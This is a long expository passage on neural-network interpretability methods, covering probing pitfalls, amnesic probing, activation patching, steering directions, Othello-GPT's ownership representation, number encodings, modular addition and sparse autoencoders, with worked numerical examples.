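Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense would be useless for the task, and trained the same kinds of network on an equal number of unselected pairs. They then trained probes on both sets of networks to tell past tense from present.

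The probe identified tense correctly 82.8% of the time when a network that averages its activations over a sentence was trained on only the past tense, and 82.9% when it was trained on both tenses. The results were similar for three other networks, and for data in which the subject or the object was always singular. When the property being probed could not have helped the network, the probes' accuracy ranged from 72% to 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes could not have relied on memorised words, because the key words in their test sentences did not appear in their training sentences.

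Much of the information was already in the word vectors, which had been trained on ordinary text. When the networks started from random word vectors, probe accuracy on tense fell to 61–63%, but it was about the same whether or not tense had varied in training. In a simpler experiment, a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes identified the strings containing "c" with accuracy well above chance, though accuracy was lower when the network was small.

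These networks were simpler than today's language models, but one counterexample is enough to show that a concept can be decodable without being used. The networks had no reason to use tense, but nobody checked whether they used it anyway. To check, a researcher would have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Removing a concept

*Amnesic probing* deletes a concept and measures the damage. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, begin with an ordinary linear probe. If *w* is its direction, scaled to length one, they replace the activations *h* with

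*h*′ = *h* − (*w · h*)*w*.

For example, if *w* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (2, 1), then *w · h* is 2 and *h*′ is (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum *w · h*′ is now 0, as it is for every other input, so this probe can no longer distinguish between inputs. Another probe may still find the concept along a different direction. The researchers train a new probe and remove its direction too, repeating this until a new probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then pass what remains to the rest of the network.

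Deleting almost anything may harm a network, so researchers compare the damage from deleting a concept with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. In a second control, they give the network the correct labels for the deleted concept and retrain its output layer. If performance doesn't recover, the procedure removed more than the concept.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicts the word at each position. BERT was right 94% of the time when the words were visible in its input. The figures in the table are percentages, except in the column for directions.

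| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, concept removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
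| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that is decodable but unused. The probes beat guessing by about 25 points, yet removing the information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. By contrast, removing coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by about 4. In a version of the test that hid the words from BERT, removing parts of speech changed some of its predictions from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

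The result for grammatical relations is less convincing because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the loss of word accuracy. The rank correlation was about 0.09 in magnitude, where 1 is a perfect match. This figure deserves little weight because it covers six properties and raw accuracies are hard to compare across them. For example, a probe can score 86% on types of name by giving every word the same label. If we subtract from each probe's accuracy the score it would get by always choosing the most common label, the rank correlation in the table rises to 0.77. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a good probe score does not show that the model uses the concept.

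The deletion is also incomplete, because it removes only what a linear probe can find. After the researchers removed coarse part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

### Removing the wrong concept

Amnesic probing assumes that the probe's direction encodes only the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely partly on another feature even when the concept alone would give perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximise the *margin*, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

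Suppose a network that predicts people's professions has two activations, *m* and *g*. The sign of *m* gives the profession and the sign of *g* gives the person's gender, but the network uses only *m* to make its prediction.

| Person | *m*, *g* before removal | *m*, *g* after removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B | 1, −3 | 2, −2 |
| C | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| D | −1, 3 | −2, 2 |

A gender probe that uses only *g* classifies all four people correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights *m* and *g* equally is also correct on all four, but with a margin of 1.41, so training tends to produce that probe. Adding *m* helps because it agrees with *g* for A and C, whose gender is hardest to tell.

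The last column shows the result of removing this probe's direction. A and B have the same profession, and the network treated them alike before the removal. Now *m* is 0 for A and 2 for B, so the network can no longer classify A. Under amnesic probing, this would count as evidence that the network uses gender, though it never did. The gender of B and D can still be read from *g*, so the removal is also incomplete, but a second round would leave nothing.

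Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real classifiers. They trained one to detect contradictions between sentences, using data in which the presence of negation words such as "nobody" never varied, so these words could not help it predict the label. They then removed "negation" by the same procedure as Elazar and colleagues. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used for the removal.

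Deleting random directions would not reveal whether a correlated feature was also removed, because random directions are unlikely to line up with that feature. Giving the labels back is a better control, because knowing a person's gender would not restore their profession. But it may miss the damage when the two are strongly correlated. Amnesic probing is therefore more informative when the output stays the same. Ravichander and colleagues make this point about suppressing a property in general. If the network still does its task, the property isn't necessary for it, but if the network fails, something else may have caused the failure.

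### Copying activations between inputs

An *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, swaps information instead of deleting it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of one component. She then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy because random damage would seldom produce "Paris".

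A whole component can carry many concepts, so researchers often swap only what lies along one direction *v*, of length one. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the activations for the first and second inputs, the second run continues with

*h*₂ + (*v · h*₁ − *v · h*₂)*v*.

Everything at right angles to *v* stays the same. If the two inputs differ in only one concept, the researcher can predict how the output should change.

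She can find *v* with *distributed alignment search*, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. She writes down a hypothesis about which variables the network computes and how it uses them. An algorithm then adjusts a direction, or a subspace of several directions, until swapping it changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

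### Dormant pathways

The algorithm searches for any direction that controls the output, so it may find one that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that turns a number *x* into three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which is always *x*. The first activation has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

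Now suppose we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third activation, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changed because the swap took the difference between the inputs from the first activation and used it to raise the second from 0 to 2. The result therefore makes it look as if the network stores its input along this direction, when it does not.

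Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model has to name Mary rather than John. They searched for a direction that records which name came first, including in a feed-forward layer. That layer's 3,072 activations affect the rest of the model only through 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Swapping activations along the direction they found there reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. But swapping the entire layer slightly increased that preference, and the reduction was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that has no effect.

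Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each component of the model adds its output. Swapping along this direction reversed the preference on average, and removing the part of the direction that has no effect made little difference. They regard this direction as a faithful representation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, and see these results as discoveries about how networks distribute information over many activations. They point out that the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4% of cases, which they would treat as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer and that three with an effect of this size would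 be enough to change it.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that removes the part of a direction with no effect on the output. In the tiny network, the test cuts the effect of swapping along the third activation to 20%, although only that activation carries the input to the output. The effect falls this far only if the remaining direction is left at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length one, as the formula for a swap requires, restores the full effect, but it does the same for the misleading direction. The test therefore cannot single out the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between good and bad directions artificial there, because rotating the three activations exchanges the roles of the two directions.

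In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply, rightly it seems, that a direction fitted this way may simply return the answer used to fit it, and that researchers should fit each direction to many examples and test it on others.

The two groups' measurements of GPT-2 agree fairly well. Wu and colleagues report an interchange intervention accuracy of 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the feed-forward layer, and Makelov and colleagues report 75% and 4%. The warning still applies to researchers who count a partial shift in the output as success. A swap shows that a direction can control the output. To argue that the network normally uses that direction, a researcher should also show that the swap changes answers on new examples and that swapping the whole component has a similar effect. The residual-stream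 direction passes both checks, and the feed-forward direction fails both.

### What TCAV's derivative shows

TCAV measures how the output would respond to a small push along a concept's direction, but a high score may not mean that the network uses the concept. In the example of profession and gender, the network's output depends only on *m*, but the gender vector gives *m* and *g* equal weight. The derivative along this vector is 0.71 for all four people, so gender gets the highest possible TCAV score, 1, even though the network does not use it.

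A derivative can also be large along a direction in which the activations never vary. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, the output is twice as sensitive to the dormant activation as to the one that carries the signal. A concept vector is unlikely to consist only of a dormant activation, which would not separate any examples, but it may include one.

TCAV's derivative is evidence that the output is sensitive to a direction, but the researcher still has to show that the direction represents the concept and that real inputs move the activations along it.

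### Good detectors that steer badly

*Steering* a model means adding a direction to its activations to change its behaviour. Researchers often reuse a probe's direction for this, but the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering.

Suppose one activation contains the concept plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first and recovers the concept exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first activation, so the difference between the average activations with and without the concept points along (1, 0). Pushing along the probe's direction would also lower the second activation, which the concept doesn't affect, so some of that push may be wasted or have side effects.

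Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes on three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best detectors ranked an example with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. To compare steering, they set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference.

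In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their detectors from a formula instead of training them, so the percentages may differ for ordinary probes.

Other recent results, including the failed corrections in *Detection Without Correction*, are consistent with this. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to steer a model toward correct answers, including using a probe's weights. In small evaluations, steering changed the outputs, but not as intended.

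Steering can fail even when a network uses a concept, because the researcher may have shifted the activations in the wrong direction. The researcher with the film reviews should therefore also try steering with the difference between the average activations for positive and negative reviews before she concludes that her model doesn't use sentiment.

### The hypothesis still comes first

All these tests start from a concept that somebody has proposed, so an auditor who had labels only for gender and race would not discover a penalty for employment gaps by using them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the search for causal alignments as "what-then-where", meaning that the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the activations. It notes that earlier work had proposed, by hand, only a few of the vast number of possible algorithms.

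A concept label can be wrong even when the causal result is perfect. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* tested the hypothesis that a network represents whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". Distributed alignment search found a subspace that matched this hypothesis perfectly, but on closer examination the researchers could break it down into representations of which words were present.

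## Cases where the network encoded a different variable

In a few cases, researchers later found the variable a network was tracking and could compare it with the one earlier probes had tested. The best-documented case comes from Othello, a game in which two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves requires working through the captures.

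### Black, white and empty

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer language model, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares such as "D3, E3", without the board or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because another copy, trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

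Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. The best linear probes were wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for linear probes trained on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% for the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation appears "nonlinear in an essential way".

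They also tested whether the network uses this representation. They adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output was a board with one square changed. They then compared the moves the network ranked highest with the legal moves on the changed board. Each illegal move included and each legal move left out counted as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

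The study's results were far above an untrained baseline, and its intervention succeeded. Its claim that the network computes and uses the board has held up well, but its claim that the representation is nonlinear has not.

### Mine and the opponent's

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recalls being impressed by these results but uneasy about the methods, which seemed too powerful. He expected networks to represent features as directions, so he suspected the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from simpler features. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had independently predicted the same thing, but Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was nonlinear.

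Nanda compared the network's activity on similar games and noticed neurons that fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on black's turn, and the reverse on white's turn. In both cases, the opponent has D1 and the current player has E2. If the next square on the diagonal, C0 in his numbering, is empty, the player can move there and capture the disc on D1.

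He then trained a linear probe only on positions with black to move, and it was almost perfect. It also did fairly well with white to move, provided he swapped its answers for black and white. A probe trained on white's turns had nearly the opposite direction for each square. The network represented whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

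Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this systematically on the same network. Linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy for colour but 99.6% for ownership ("mine", "yours" or "empty"), slightly more than the 98.7% for nonlinear colour probes. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks and got similar results, with about 75% for colour and up to 99.5% for ownership. Both groups also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

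The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a probe's direction to the activations at each layer, without adjusting them step by step. When they changed a disc's owner this way, the network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, it averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

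Li and colleagues' interventions succeeded with the wrong variable because each one changed a single position, where the player to move was fixed. If black is about to move, turning a black disc white is the same as giving it to the opponent. To distinguish colour from ownership, an intervention has to transfer a representation between positions with different players to move. For example, a researcher could copy the representation of a black disc from a position with black to move into one with white to move. The network should then treat the disc as black if it represents colour, and as white if it represents ownership.

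### Why linear colour probes fail

Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If we write black as 1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is the product *m* × *t*. A linear probe that reads *m* and *t* computes a score *am* + *bt* + *k* and predicts black when the score is positive.

| Owner | To move | Colour | Score |
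|---|---|---|---|
| Current player | Black | Black | *a* + *b* + *k* |
| Current player | White | White | *a* − *b* + *k* |
| Opponent | Black | White | −*a* + *b* + *k* |
| Opponent | White | Black | −*a* − *b* + *k* |

The scores in the two black rows add up to 2*k*, and so do the scores in the two white rows. Because these totals are equal, the probe can't get every row right, which would require a positive total for black and a negative total for white. It can get three rows right. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *k* = −1, the scores are 1, −1, −1 and −3, and only the last is wrong. If the four cases are equally common, no linear rule can exceed 75% accuracy.

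Training will usually produce a worse result. When the four cases are equally common, the cross-entropy loss is lowest with *a*, *b* and *k* all zero, which amounts to guessing. The 75% in the experiments includes empty squares, so it matches the theoretical limit only by coincidence. About 47% of squares are empty, and a linear probe can identify these easily. If the probe got all of them right, it needed to get only about 53% of the discs right to reach 75% overall.

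A nonlinear probe, however, can compute the colour as |*m* + *t*| − 1, with two hidden units per square. Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probe did something like this. If so, its high accuracy was evidence that the colours were decodable, but the probe itself did the last step of the computation.

Whether a representation counts as linear depends on which variable the researcher chooses. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron encoding the square of the distance between two objects. The network represents distance nonlinearly, but it represents the squared distance, which Newton's law uses, linearly. They warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, as when people label Othello pieces black or white because those labels seem sensible to someone looking at the board. The rules of Othello treat both colours alike, and Othello-GPT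 predicts moves for both players, so it only needs to represent whether a piece belongs to the player about to move.

### What the colour probe's score was worth

Garg found that a linear colour probe did worse than a baseline that ignored captures, the hard part of the game. The probe's accuracy was 0.74, while the baseline's was 0.80. This was the most detailed of the baselines Garg computed from the list of moves. It used whether anyone had played on a square, which player did so and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

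With ownership labels, the same information gives a floor of 0.81. A linear probe scored 0.99, achieving 92% of the possible improvement over that floor, which is good evidence that the network computes the captures. A nonlinear colour probe scored 0.89, or 45% of the possible improvement, though Garg trained it on much less data than Li and colleagues used.

A floor based only on the position of the square and the number of moves played scored 0.62, and the linear colour probe recovered 33% of the headroom above it. A researcher who chose this floor might have concluded that the network represents colour weakly.

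### Limits of the ownership account

Ownership is the right variable for most of Othello-GPT's behaviour, but not all of it. Hazineh and colleagues found that a one-layer network also encodes ownership linearly, but their interventions suggested that the network hardly uses this information. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer did use it. In their eight-layer network, changing the representation in the last two layers had almost no effect on the predicted moves, although probes were most accurate near the end. They suspect that the network has already used the information by then.

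Nanda and colleagues expected the network to compute the board before the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, however, it often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Few squares are empty late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. The network still uses the board at this stage, because interventions on its board representation in the second half of the game reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

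They also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move flipped. This surprised them because a transformer doesn't update the board one move at a time as a person would. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc changed the predicted moves largely as expected, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69.

More recent work asks whether even the ownership probes describe the representation too simply. A linear probe for the whole board consists of 192 directions, three for each square, with nothing to connect the direction for "mine on D3" to the one for "mine on D4". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has to build all of them from shared parts. It learns a vector *r* for each square and a vector *f* for each of the three labels. It turns the activations into a matrix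 *B*, and scores a square and label together as

*r*ᵀ*Bf*.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and two for each label. One of the two label dimensions mainly separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates the two players. The square vectors roughly reproduce the layout of the board. Interventions based on the probe left almost no errors, and the researchers could recover the ordinary linear probes from the new probe's parameters.

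Lee and colleagues suggest that directions found by linear probes may be projections of a richer structure. Their evidence from Othello-GPT is interesting but limited. Their probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear one, but most of this reduction involves no shared structure. Only the differences between a square's three scores affect the prediction, so the linear probe needs just two directions per square instead of three. That change alone reduces it to 65,536 parameters, and the new probe has only 14% fewer. The layout of the square vectors is more persuasive, because the probe's training did not include information about which squares are neighbours. But the training did use ownership labels from the start, so the probe could not have discovered ownership by itself.

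Other game-playing networks also encode pieces by ownership rather than color. Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du found the same thing in Go-playing models. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, recovered the board from a model trained on chess games using linear probes with labels relative to the player about to move. This result extends the pattern to a less symmetrical game, since white and black pawns move in opposite directions.

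### Numbers as values and as digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) doubted the obvious hypothesis that some direction in a language model's activations tracks a number's size. Their reason was the mistakes models make in arithmetic. If a model stored a slightly inaccurate value, its wrong answers should cluster near the right one, such as 346 or 349 when the answer is 347. Instead, the errors were often in single digits, as when a model answers 447.

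In "Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10", probes for a number's whole value recovered the exact number in under 1% of cases. Probes that predicted each base-10 digit separately reached accuracies of 91% and 92% in the two models tested. These probes treated each digit as a point on a circle, with 9 next to 0.

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They used linear probes to predict the logarithms of numbers in addition problems and found that the values were linearly encoded. They also changed a model's answers by adding vectors to its activations.

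The two results are compatible because they use different measures of success. Suppose a probe estimates whole numbers from 0 to 999 with errors that have a standard deviation of 50. Its *R*² is 0.97, but its estimate rounds to the exact number less than 1% of the time. A model could easily have a direction for approximate size and also represent each digit separately.

A value probe can also score well when the model encodes digits rather than the value. If a model represented the hundreds digit only as a point on a circle, the best linear probe could still explain about 63% of the variation in numbers from 0 to 999. The probe would go wrong mainly for numbers below 100 and in the 900s, because 0 and 9 are next to each other on the circle.

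Logarithms make this easier still, because a number's logarithm depends heavily on how many digits it has. If a dataset's numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one to a million, the number of digits alone can predict the logarithm with an *R*² of 1 − 1/36, or about 0.97. A study of this kind should therefore report a baseline that uses only the number's length, and perhaps its first digit.

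Zhu and colleagues' interventions are evidence that the direction they found affects the model's answers, so their result isn't merely a product of the measure. But the digit account is more useful for predicting a model's mistakes, because a single noisy value could not explain why a model gets the hundreds digit wrong and the other two right.

### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where nine plus five is two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. A researcher working from a list of concepts would probably have looked for the two numbers, their ordinary sum and perhaps whether that sum exceeds 112.

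The researchers instead noticed that the network's weights and activations were periodic. They applied a Fourier transform, which expresses a pattern as a combination of waves, and found that a few frequencies accounted for nearly all of the structure. For each of these frequencies *w*, the network represents an input *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle. It then combines the two inputs with identities such as

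cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

The score for each possible answer *c* is roughly a sum of terms cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), one for each frequency *w*. When *c* is the right answer, every term is 1. A wrong answer may make one term close to 1, but seldom all of them.

A linear probe for the size of *a* would find almost no sign of it here, even though the network represents *a* completely. Suppose the network uses a frequency at which the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle 14 times. A number's two coordinates on the circle determine it exactly, because no two numbers land on the same point. But the best linear prediction of *a* from those coordinates has an *R*² of about 0.003, because neighbouring numbers are far apart on the circle and numbers that differ by eight are close together.

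### A disagreement over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the group of permutations of five objects, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on several groups and proposed that the networks all use a version of the same method. On this account, a network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices of the two inputs and finds the element whose matrix best matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, which gives the circles described above.

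In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) argue that networks trained on permutations of five and six objects use a different algorithm. The networks sort permutations into *cosets*, equal-sized classes defined by a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the permutations of five objects fall into five cosets according to where they send the first object. With enough such facts about two permutations, a network can work out their combination without multiplying matrices.

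These accounts are hard to tell apart because their variables overlap. A permutation can be written as a matrix of zeros and ones, where the 1 in the first column marks the position the first object moves to. A unit that detects "the first object goes to position three" therefore has the same activity as one entry of this matrix, and an analysis designed to find matrices will find them in a network that uses cosets. Testing whether the matrix entries can be decoded, or even whether deleting them harms the network, may not show which variable the network uses.

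Stander and colleagues' account has the advantage of describing what individual units do, and it makes predictions that the matrix account doesn't, such as that a unit should respond the same way to every permutation in a coset. But the groups they studied have many useful subgroups. The integers modulo 113 have no subgroups except the trivial one and the whole group, because 113 is prime, so exact cosets cannot explain addition there.

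### Recognising a probe for the wrong variable

The linear colour probe's accuracy stayed between 74.4% and 75.0% at seven of the eight places where Nanda and colleagues measured it. At those seven places, the ownership probe's accuracy rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. If a network builds up a variable over its layers, the probe's accuracy should usually rise. Accuracy that is clearly above chance but hardly changes suggests that the probe is detecting something simpler, such as which squares are occupied.

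Another warning sign is a nonlinear probe that is much more accurate than a linear one. The network may represent the concept nonlinearly, or the nonlinear probe may be combining two variables that the network represents separately. To check, a researcher can split the data by a likely second variable and train a linear probe on each part. If both probes are accurate and their directions are nearly opposite, the labelled concept is probably the product of two other variables.

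Suppose the researcher with the film reviews collects reviews that each reply to an earlier one, and the model encodes only whether the two agree and whether the earlier review was favourable. A new review is favourable if it agrees with a favourable review or disagrees with a hostile one. If all four combinations are equally common, her linear sentiment probe will have near-chance accuracy. If she trains one probe on replies to favourable reviews and another on replies to hostile reviews, both will do well, but their directions will be opposite.

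A researcher can also look at which examples the probe gets wrong. An average accuracy of 75% could mean that the probe is right about three quarters of the time on every kind of input, or that it is perfect on some kinds and performs at chance on the rest. When the variable is a number, she should check how often the probe's predictions exactly match the true values as well as how strongly they correlate, and look at the model's mistakes as well as the probe's.

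These checks are easy to run, but each requires a guess about how to divide the data or what kind of error to look for. Players take turns in Othello, so dividing the data by whose turn it was was an obvious guess. Ordinary text offers far more possibilities, and a researcher may never try the right one. Nanda found ownership by examining individual neurons before he had a hypothesis about it, and the periodic patterns in the modular-addition network were visible without any labels.

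## Finding concepts without a list

Nanda found piece ownership by studying individual neurons, which is slow work even in a small network trained on a simple game. Unsupervised discovery automates the search for candidate concepts. One family of methods groups pieces of the input that produce similar activations in the network. Another, which includes sparse autoencoders, breaks the activations into parts.

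### Grouping pieces of images

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE, which makes TCAV's picture folders automatically. They argue that people who pick the concepts themselves may pick the wrong ones, which severely limits what they can discover.

To explain how a network recognises police vans, ACE starts with 50 photographs of them. It cuts each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so the pieces include whole objects, parts such as wheels, and patches of texture. This gives about 7,250 pieces. ACE resizes each piece to fill a normal input image, runs it through the network and records the activations at a late layer. It then groups the pieces by *k-means clustering*, which repeatedly assigns each piece to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and moves each centre to the average of its pieces.

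Next, ACE discards the pieces that lie far from the centre of their cluster. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so its pieces form a cluster, but grass that appears in only one photograph doesn't, so ACE discards it. TCAV then uses each remaining cluster as a set of examples and scores how important that concept is to the class. It found that the network relied on the lettering "Police" but not on the asphalt.

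ACE's clusters made sense to people. Thirty participants were shown six images, one of which came from a different concept, and found the odd one out 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. They agreed less when asked to describe a cluster in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

The most important concept for basketball photographs was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they looked at. A researcher listing concepts for this class would include the ball but might well forget the jerseys.

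The researchers checked the importance scores by removing the five highest-scoring concepts from test images. The network then misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. They also pasted pieces of each class's top four concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned over 80% of these collages to the right class, although the pieces no longer formed an object. These tests provide good evidence, beyond TCAV's derivatives, that the concepts matter to the network.

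ACE can find only concepts that are visible in a piece of an image. No piece of an Othello game record shows that a disc belongs to the player about to move. To find a concept like that, an algorithm has to search the activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model can represent more concepts than it has units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these concepts. It has many more latents than the layer has activations, but only a few can be active for any one input. The reasoning is that any one sentence contains only a few of the huge number of concepts found in a large body of text.

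The *encoder* turns the activations *x* into a list of latent values *z*, and the *decoder* uses these values to produce an approximation *x̂* of the original activations:

*z* = max(0, *E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*.

Here *E* and *D* are matrices of weights, and *b* and *c* are lists of constants. Each column of *D* is the direction for one latent. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. This fits the encoder well, since each row of *E* computes a weighted sum of the activations, as a probe does.

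Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λΣ*zᵢ*.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the latents, with weight λ. The *TopK* variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest latent values for each input, setting the rest to zero.

In a small example, a layer has two activations and its TopK autoencoder has three latents, with *K* = 1 and all constants set to zero. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, each of length one.

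| Latent | Direction | Value for *x* = (3, 4) | Value for *x* = (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 3.6 |

For the first input, the autoencoder keeps only latent 3 and reconstructs 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the input exactly. For the second, it reconstructs 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88), with a squared error of 0.04. Without latent 3, it would have to use latent 2 for the second input, and the squared error would rise to 4. If many inputs resemble these two, training will therefore tend to produce a direction close to (0.6, 0.8).

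The penalty has a similar effect. Latents 1 and 2 together can also reconstruct (3, 4), with values of 3 and 4, but the penalty is then 7λ, compared with 5λ for latent 3 alone.

This procedure makes no reference to meaning, so the researcher has to find out what latent 3 stands for by inspecting the inputs that activate it most or by using automated labelling.

### Rhymes and sums

The best-known discoveries of this kind come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million latents, that approximates the output of the model's feed-forward layers instead of reconstructing the activations it receives. This let them trace which latents influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

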